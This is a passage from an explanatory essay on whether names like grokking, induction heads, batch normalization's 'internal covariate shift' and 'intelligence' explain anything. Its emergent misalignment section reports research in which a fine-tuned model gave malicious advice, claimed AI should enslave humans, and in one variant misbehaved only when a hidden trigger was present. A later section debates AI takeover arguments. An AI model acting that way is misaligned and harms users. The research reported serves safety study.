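This isn't the only method that networks learn. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named it the "clock" and found an alternative they called the "pizza". Some of their networks ran several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a simpler kind of network used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here, and that different training settings led to different circuits.

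Researchers have also extended the account to new cases. Multiplication on a clock had seemed to need a messier method that used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been looking for the wrong waves, and that the network turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them only requires adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues had pointed out this equivalence between multiplication and addition in 2022. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that does sums with pictures of numbers.

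Researchers agree less about what causes the delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes it to competition between memorizing the training examples and learning a general method. Memorizing needs larger parameters for every extra example, while the general method needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are, so with enough data weight decay eventually favours the general method. One surprising prediction is that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it is retrained on a small enough part of the data, because memorizing then needs smaller parameters than the general method. Barez and colleagues list this "ungrokking" among the account's confirmed predictions.

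But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues had turned it off for the million-step example that made grokking famous, though the networks in the 2023 study did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simplified model will generalize late without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that a network trained without weight decay generalized, then lost the ability after about 10 million steps on the same data. The competition account doesn't predict this loss.

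Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data and has no competing circuits for memorizing and generalizing. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, looked instead at the overall size of a network's parameters. They thought many sizes fit the training data well but only a narrow range generalizes, so a network that starts with large parameters would fit early and generalize late. Using this idea, they made networks grok on images, language and molecules, where the delay is normally small or absent, and eliminated grokking on arithmetic.

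These ideas may answer different questions. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) suggests that the circuits determine what a network learns and the size of its parameters determines when it generalizes, though so far the two are only known to change at the same time. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a formula for the delay in linear models. When weight decay is weak, halving it should double the delay, and measurements on modular addition followed the predicted scaling. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), surveys now emphasize that several mechanisms can coexist. As with "gene", finding a mechanism showed that "grokking" covered more than one thing.

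The results may not carry over to large language models. Developers train these models on far more text and repeat it far less often, and Barez and colleagues write that nobody has shown the quantitative findings transfer. The hidden measures of progress are also mostly useful in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues could calculate theirs only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

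### In-context learning

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers drew attention to GPT-3's ability to do a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. They called this in-context learning. For example, when given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 would often translate the new word. The researchers knew how much the examples helped and that larger models made better use of them, but not how the models used them.

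Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed a mechanism for in-context learning that uses two attention heads. The first head marks each token with the one before it. The second, called the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "A B" has already appeared in a text and "A" appears again, the induction head makes "B" more likely. The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

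"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference in loss was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

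The models' mistakes changed as the mechanism implies. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it, Olsson and colleagues also changed the design of the models. An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer model can't form one, and such models never learned much from context. When the researchers let each head see a blend of every token and the one before it, one-layer models became able to learn from context and deeper models gained the ability sooner. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the researchers' evidence was mainly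 correlational, and they rated it medium.

Later work has made the timing predictable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found a simple equation that predicts when induction heads form, using only the amount of text processed at each training step and the length of each passage. It works for models of any size. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of the task and found that the time needed grows with the square of the passage length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long.

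The larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has held up less well. In 2023 two groups found another mechanism, in which some heads produce a pattern of activity that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". This pattern is called a function vector. When researchers add it to a model that has been given no examples, the model often performs the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) noted that some of these heads behave like induction heads and others don't.

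In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they gave a model examples with the answers shuffled. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how far this restored the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt next disabled attention heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, as earlier studies had found, but some heads scored highly on both the induction and function vector measures. With the strongest function vector heads left intact, disabling the remaining induction heads in models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy by about as little as disabling random heads did. Disabling function vector heads that weren't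 strong induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

Much of the conflict came from the name "in-context learning." Olsson and colleagues measured how much a long text helps a model predict the next token, and noted that others used the term for learning a task from examples, which is what Yin and Steinhardt measured. In all but the smallest models, disabling induction heads affected Olsson and colleagues' measure more than disabling function vector heads did. Both groups could therefore be right about what they measured.

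Induction heads may still help a model develop function vector heads. In one family of models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They only conjecture that induction heads help, since some function vector heads had never behaved like induction heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also found that removing the strongest induction heads harmed the model more than removing random ones, but warned that heads can show the copying pattern without the model depending on them.

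### Internal covariate shift

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization, which made image-recognition networks train much faster. In one comparison, a network reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many steps. The method rescales each unit's output. Suppose a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images. Subtracting the average, 5, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.24, turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then applies a scale and an offset that it learns in training.

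Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization helps because it reduces a problem they called internal covariate shift. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so as the earlier layers learn, the distribution of inputs to the later layers keeps changing and those layers have to readjust. In their account, batch normalization keeps these distributions steadier.

This explanation had parts and was easy to picture, and people repeated it for several years. In a 2017 lecture at a leading machine-learning conference, the researcher Ali Rahimi complained that the field said batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift, without an experiment or theorem showing that reducing it speeds up training. "Internal covariate shift" was a semantic stopsign for people who repeated the phrase without asking for such evidence.

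However, if batch normalization helps by making each layer's inputs steadier, making them unsteady again should remove the benefit. Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues at MIT tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after each batch normalization and changing the noise's average and spread at every step. The noisy network still trained faster than a network without normalization, even though its layers received less stable inputs.

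Santurkar and her colleagues had a second test that meets the possible objection that random noise isn't the same as a shift caused by learning. They measured how much the best direction for adjusting a layer changes when the layers before it update. Batch normalization often failed to reduce this change and sometimes increased it.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues challenged the original explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing "internal covariate shift". They proposed that it makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. This is probably only part of the answer. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that in very deep networks without shortcuts between layers, batch normalization makes gradients grow explosively at the start of training. Few people checked the original explanation, perhaps partly because practitioners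 who only wanted faster training could use the method without knowing why it worked.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and reported the results in *Emergent Misalignment* in early 2025. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied unsafe code without mentioning the danger. After this training, the model's answers in conversations unrelated to code sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a wider set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight questions.

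"Emergent" here means that the broad misbehaviour appeared although nobody had trained the model for it. It does not refer to model size. The name doesn't explain the misbehaviour, but Betley and colleagues ruled out several explanations with control experiments.

| What the model trained on | What happened | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | No broad misbehaviour | Any further training on code causes it |
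| The same unsafe code, requested for a security class | No broad misbehaviour | The code itself causes it |
| Compliance with harmful requests | It accepted many more harmful requests but rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions | The model has only lost its habit of refusing |
| Unsafe code only when a trigger phrase was present | Broad misbehaviour, but almost only with the trigger | Ordinary tests will always reveal it |

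The security class is the most informative control because the code was the same. The difference in results therefore probably came from what the examples implied about the character of the assistant writing it. Betley and colleagues said a full explanation remained an open problem.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for that character inside the model a few months later. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many "features", each active on certain kinds of text. They compared these features before and after the harmful training. One that had grown stronger, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore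 the misaligned model.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four models with public parameters. Harmful training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened ones related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made a normal model misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. This suggests that models learn the character from ordinary text and that later harmful training only makes it more active.

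In work that Barez and colleagues describe, persona features also predicted whether a newly trained model would become misaligned. In related research, researchers used a measure of a character trait, such as malice, to identify harmful examples in the training data before training began.

None of this fully explains why training on unsafe code strengthens a general character instead of teaching one bad habit. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues have offered a partial answer. They could train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalize it for changing its behaviour on others. Without the penalty, training found the general solution, which fitted the data with smaller changes to the parameters. This resembles the competition account of grokking, in which training also favours the more efficient solution. Their answer doesn't explain why a model that has the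 character shows it in only a fifth of its answers, or why the rates vary so much between models.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue for a rival description, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They found that answers became more extreme and, when the model played the same character repeatedly, less consistent. If a single villain had taken over, one might instead expect consistent answers. In one large model, the internal patterns for different characters had also become less varied. The two accounts are compatible, because strengthening one character could blur the others, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

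### Can a circuit be just another label?

On their own, "the model adds because it has an addition circuit" and "the model is malicious because its toxic persona feature is active" explain no more than the candidate's answer about opium. They only move the dormitive virtue inside the network. Whether researchers have explained the behavior depends on what they can add to these sentences.

For modular addition, they can add a great deal. The account gives the steps, and anyone can use it to predict what should happen if a part changes. For example, with every frequency except 14 removed, the network should have most trouble telling the right answer from those that are 8 away. The account also does well on the third check that Berti and colleagues propose, whether researchers can ignore the remaining details, because formulas could replace most of the neurons with almost no loss.

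The induction-head explanation passes a similar test for copying tasks, since it implies that a model should have trouble with "Mrs Potter". Function vectors are less well understood. Researchers can move a vector from one prompt to another and see the model perform the task, but this doesn't explain how the model turns the vector into an answer, so "represents the task" is still partly a filler term.

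Researchers understand the toxic persona feature roughly as well as Sertürner understood morphine when he had just isolated it. They can identify the feature separately from its effect, because it is active when a normal model reads about villains. They can also increase or reduce it and see the behaviour change. They can't yet trace the steps from the feature to a particular malicious answer. The name "toxic persona" could make this gap easy to miss, because readers already know how a villain behaves and may feel that they know how the feature works too.

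Even a complete circuit would leave some questions open. Nanda and colleagues explained how their network adds, but the circuit alone doesn't explain why it became apparent only after long training. An explanation in terms of parts can also be wrong. Internal covariate shift came with a clear account of layers and their inputs, but an experiment showed that the account was false.

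## "Intelligence" as an explanation

In March 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel applied Yudkowsky's argument against "emergence" to "intelligence", a word that Yudkowsky used himself. *The Futility of Intelligence* (Kruel, 2012) follows Yudkowsky's essay almost line by line. Kruel was attacking the claim that an advanced AI would defeat humanity because it would be more intelligent. He argued that someone who accepts this claim still can't predict anything the AI will do. He also quoted the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to define it.

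Kruel repeated both of Yudkowsky's exercises. In one of his sentences, an AI takes over the world "by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology". If we delete the reference to intelligence, the AI still takes over the world by inventing nanotechnology. Kruel argued that if we replace "intelligence" with "magic", the sentence fits exactly the same outcomes.

A reader replied that the deletion works only because the sentence already describes how the AI wins. Suppose instead that the AI wins by doing something nobody can foresee. Most unforeseeable actions don't conquer anything, so something has to pick out the few that do, and "intelligence" is a name for it.

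### The cheetah and the general

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger who then wrote as Yvain, answered that "intelligent" works like "fast". If a cheetah won a race because it was fast, it didn't win because of a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. If the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win them through luck, larger armies or better weapons. Saying that the cheetah was fast is informative even though a biologist could go on to explain its speed by its muscles.

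This resembles Lewis's defence of "dormitive virtue", since "intelligence" also indicates roughly where the cause lies. But we can measure a cheetah's speed before it races. If the only evidence of Lee's intelligence is that he won, we are explaining his victories by a tendency to win. Alexander suggested looking for separate evidence, such as a general's skill at chess or his grades at the West Point military academy, where Lee came second in his class.

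Another reader asked how anyone could tell skill from luck. A general who wins four even battles in a row may look like a genius, but if all generals were equally competent, one in sixteen would do the same by chance. Alexander replied that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, the general is about 93 per cent likely to be skilled. That is close to what Bayes' rule gives if a skilled general always wins. But if only one general in a hundred is that good, the figure drops to about 14 per cent. The reader compared singling out the winning general to the way some investment companies start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the rest.

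Even a general who really is skilled may be skilled only at war, which would be a poor reason to make him president. Alexander replied that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and chef, however much anyone trained it. Humans can't have evolved a separate faculty for submarine warfare, so he thought something general must explain why we would beat dogs at all of these. He expected anything above the human level to have the same kind of advantage over us.

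One reader doubted that extra intelligence would keep helping forever. Computer scientists have proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a person who can look up the right moves will at least draw with any opponent, however intelligent. If much of life is like checkers, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Whether it does depends on the task, so examining the word "intelligence" can't settle the question.

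Kruel's *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’* conceded that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but said that it can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to win or by how much. He compared this use of the word to the way *Star Trek*'s writers typed "tech" into a script wherever the plot needed a solution and left consultants to supply the technical terms later. Alexander was right that "because it was intelligent" rules something out, but it doesn't measure an advantage, as Kruel said. People who warn about AI need such a measure if they want to say how large the danger is.

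### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Yudkowsky had considered the problem in October 2008, more than three years before the parody. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what he was predicting when he called Garry Kasparov highly intelligent at chess. He couldn't predict Kasparov's moves or even distinguish them from a lesser grandmaster's, because for either player he could only guess the best move he himself could see. But he could predict that the game would end in one of the positions where Kasparov had won.

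That prediction can fail, whereas "vital force" made every outcome equally likely. Chess ratings, which are based on past results, make numerical predictions of this kind. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the points in their games. Because a rating comes only from games, it explains a past win no better than a dormitive virtue would. But it also predicts results against new opponents, and those results could prove it wrong.

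In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport because he believes the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. We can change each of these beliefs and work out what follows. A friend who had moved to the city yesterday might get lost, and one who wanted to keep him there might drive somewhere else. This explains much less than an account of how the brain works would, but it gives "intelligence" something like parts, which "vital force" lacked.

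It also shows what is missing from "the AI would win because it is intelligent". We know that Kasparov wants to win, and the rules of chess define winning. Someone who makes the claim about an AI has to say what the AI is trying to do and why skill would decide the contest. A reader of another of Yudkowsky's essays pointed out that intelligence doesn't help at all with a fair roulette wheel, helps a little in blackjack and helps a great deal in chess.

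### Ten bits of optimization

That essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to put a number on how well something gets what it wants. List the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and count how many are at least as good as the one it reached. Then

optimization power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings opens a door. Someone who wants the door open and finds that setting has reached the best of 1,024 outcomes, which counts as 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good.

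The number of bits also measures how surprising the result would be if nobody had aimed at it. A random setting would open the door once in 1,024 tries, so an open door is evidence that someone wanted it open. One reader objected that this gives only half of a likelihood ratio. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of exactly 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, however unlikely it was by chance.

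The measure also gives the same 10 bits to a person who tries all 1,024 settings one after another and to one who works out the answer by looking at the wiring. Readers complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts, and that a rich or powerful person can also reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and had not meant raw bits to measure it. "Efficient" addresses the case of the person who tries every setting, and "cross-domain" that of someone who is good at only one task, but the formula includes neither.

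It also needs a list of what would happen by default. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what counts as a "random try" when we say that a solution would take a million of them. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same taco could represent very different amounts of optimization. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as far more bits of optimization, although both are equally easy to press.

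The same post points out that the measure uses only the order of preference, so the second-best of three outcomes always scores about 0.6 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post tries to include how much better each outcome is, but then adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening changes the score.

Finally, we have to know the preferences. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence, it would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that assuming a mind is at work is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in predicting the outcome than it takes to describe what the mind wants. He admitted that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems, and presented it as an ideal for comparison.

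### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in the mid-2000s that covers many tasks at once. They summarized intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and an environment responds to its actions with rewards. Their formula is

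Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a program can describe.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for one environment is 3 bits long and the shortest for another is 10 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so success in the simpler one counts 128 times as much. A program that can only play chess gets a low score because chess is only one of very many environments.

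No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so people can only estimate the score. K also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language whose shortest program describes a world that rewards doing nothing, and a stone would then score well. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased without some restriction on the machine that runs the programs. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a simplified version. In results of this kind, no agent does better on average than any other if every possible environment counts equally, because for each world that rewards a strategy, another punishes it.

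So "intelligent in general" has to mean good at some favoured set of tasks rather than at every possible task, and the formula specifies that set explicitly. Like Yudkowsky's measure in bits, the formula leaves out efficiency, so an agent that needs a billion years to choose each move can score as highly as a quick one.

### One factor in people

Neither formula shows whether someone who is good at one task tends to be good at others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews psychologists' later findings. A single weighted sum of the scores, called the first principal component, typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people. Different sets of tests give nearly the same *g*,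 with correlations above 0.95, and *g* helps predict people's education, job performance and health.

As a statistic, *g* rules out a lot. If being strong in one area usually meant being weak in another, the correlations would be negative, and if talents were unrelated, they would be near zero. This evidence makes Alexander's guess that a good general would probably also be good at chess reasonable but uncertain.

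A problem arises when someone says that people do well on many tests *because* they have a high *g*. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the American biologist Stephen Jay Gould called this reification, or treating a statistic as a thing inside the head. Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the pattern in the scores, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that would cause the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed that it is the speed of the brain or a particular network within it.

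At least three theories explain the pattern without any single cause. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, all equally important, and each test uses 500 chosen at random. Two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component captures

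(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

of the variation. For ten tests correlated at 0.5, this is 55 per cent, well within the range that psychologists find in people, although no general ability went into the calculation.

According to the mutualism theory, abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading improves reasoning. Process overlap theory holds that different tests use overlapping sets of mental processes, so a person with poor attention will do badly on many tests, even though each test also requires other processes.

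These theories can fit the same table of correlations, but they predict different effects from an intervention. If a single capacity causes the pattern, improving it should raise scores on every test that depends on it. If mutualism is right, teaching a child vocabulary should gradually help with other skills too. Under Thomson's theory, the lessons should help only with tests that use the abilities they improved. "She did well because of her high *g*" leaves open which theory is right, so it is a placeholder for an explanation.

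### One factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same method to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models. Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models but followed how the pattern changed over time. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used only benchmarks created since 2023. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 parts of one difficult benchmark. The table also includes an earlier result by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer reports.

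| Study | What it covered | Variation captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | About half |
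| Kearns | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the shared variation, or 41% on a different scale |

The correlations are strong even between unlike tasks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So if a model does well at coding, we should expect it to do well on science questions too. Kearns tested such predictions by hiding one part of the benchmark at a time. In all 19 cases, estimates based on the other 18 parts predicted the best models' scores on the hidden part better than model size did.

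None of this shows that the models contain a single general ability. If we tested children aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer language models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Scores may also correlate because models learn from similar text and developers work to improve results on well-known benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses the same method, calls its analogy with human test-takers mathematical, not cognitive.

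Kearns suspected that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. After adjusting for size and stretching the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores have little room to move, Kearns found two large factors, which explained 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation. Stretching the scale without adjusting for size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the single factor split because of the change of scale. Whether the analysis finds one general ability or two depends partly on the scale the researcher chooses, which is a good reason not to treat either answer as a discovery about what is inside the models.

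Krakauer also argues that the general factor is declining as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among the four models from late 2024 onwards. This drop is very weak evidence of a decline, because unrelated random scores for four models would give about 60 per cent. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the decline.

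His other evidence is that most benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the general factor, with an average correlation of −0.24. But subtracting an average with nearly equal weights from five scores forces the correlations among the remainders to average about −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

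Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look about the same in both. Epoch AI also found a second, much smaller factor that mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits the contingent world slightly better, because it suggests that Anthropic's work on some skills didn't carry over to others. However, the factor was of borderline statistical significance.

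A better test would be to train a model on one skill and measure its progress on an unrelated one that nobody had tried to improve. The result matters for forecasting. If skills improve together only because developers work on each of them, progress on tasks that no company pays for could be slow even while the average benchmark score keeps rising.

### Does general intelligence exist?

Many tests of AI have the same problem with definitions that Kruel complained about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged that nearly half of those definitions were contested. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore be evidence of reasoning in one sense but not another.

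One response is to divide "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, into parts that people can measure separately. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as an AI that can do as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and do them at least as well. They took their list of abilities, such as memory, reasoning and knowledge, from a leading theory of human intelligence. This definition makes it possible to test the claim that a system is an AGI, because a low score on memory would count against it. But psychologists worked out the list by studying how abilities vary among people, and machines may have different strengths and weaknesses. An average score can also mislead, since a system with perfect scores on nine of ten abilities and zero on the tenth would get 90 per cent.

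Other researchers doubt that adding up abilities measures intelligence. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, argued in 2019 that developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score needn't show any general ability to reason. Krakauer and colleagues similarly distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable, but they wouldn't call it intelligent, because it can't use what it does in one calculation to invent a method for another. They think of intelligence as doing "more with less", as when physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electricity and sound. A test for this would have to measure how much data and computation a system needs to learn something new, as well as how well it performs afterwards.

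Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the concept of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports an exchange from late 2025 between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is specialized and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play far worse than computers because they have too little memory to search through many possible moves.

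Hassabis answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system must specialize to some extent. But he said the human brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, a system of its kind could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He was also impressed that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

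LeCun and Hassabis agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that people are better at some tasks than others, so LeCun's chess example counts only against the universal kind of intelligence, which Hassabis wasn't defending. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory is weak because an old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, including one that learns, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The invention of chess is better evidence for his view, because it shows what people can do with the time and memory they actually have.

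LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that AGI is a flawed goal even on its most coherent definition, and that developers should aim for specialized systems that can adapt. If "adaptable" means able to learn new tasks quickly, adaptability is close to what Chollet wanted to measure.

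The two men also disagree about something that events could settle. LeCun said that language models will not lead to human-level AI. Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" it, as Fortune (2026) reported. A few months later, according to The Decoder, he said that AGI was possible within five years. His two remarks are consistent, but no one can check the forecast without knowing what would count as AGI. Legg, his co-founder, has suggested 2028 for a "minimal AGI" that can handle many human cognitive tasks, but such a system could fall well short of what Hassabis has in mind.

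### Uses that predict and uses that name a gap

"Kasparov will win because he is the better player" makes a real prediction because we know what he is trying to do, skill matters in chess, and his earlier games are evidence of his skill that doesn't depend on this one. "This model will probably do well on the new benchmark, because it does well on most others" is also a prediction that anyone can check. People can make both predictions without knowing how the player or the model works, and neither prediction explains how they work.

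To turn "The AI would take over the world because it is intelligent" into a prediction of the same kind, the speaker would have to say what goal the AI would have, which tasks it would have to succeed at, and how systems with similar scores have done at those tasks against people trying to stop them. Without those details, the sentence rules out little more than brute force and luck as explanations. It may still be true, and Kruel's parody gives no reason to think an AI would lose.

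When someone is asked *how* a person or a machine solves a new problem and answers "intelligence", they have only named what they don't know. One of Kruel's readers compared the word to "iron ore" before modern chemistry, when people could say only that it was the kind of rock they got iron from. Miners could still use the term to find more of it. Another reader recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared intelligence to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as someone explores them. Chess programs fit this comparison. Once programmers could describe how a machine searches through moves and scores the positions, they could explain its wins without calling it intelligent, and they could work out what it would do if they halved its search depth.

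## "Just next-token prediction" and "stochastic parrot"

People who doubt that language models are intelligent often say that a model "just predicts the next token" or is a "stochastic parrot". They offer both as reasons not to be impressed by a good answer, but the two claims differ. As Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, parrots copy sounds and don't predict words, while a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to what they mean.

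### The argument about form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

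Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the costs and harms of ever larger models. Readers assume that whoever produced a fluent sentence meant it, but when a program produces one, perhaps nobody is answerable for whether it is true. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

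The claim about meaning rests on an argument from the year before, which Bender and Koller (2020) set out in *Climbing towards NLU* ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). It has three premises:

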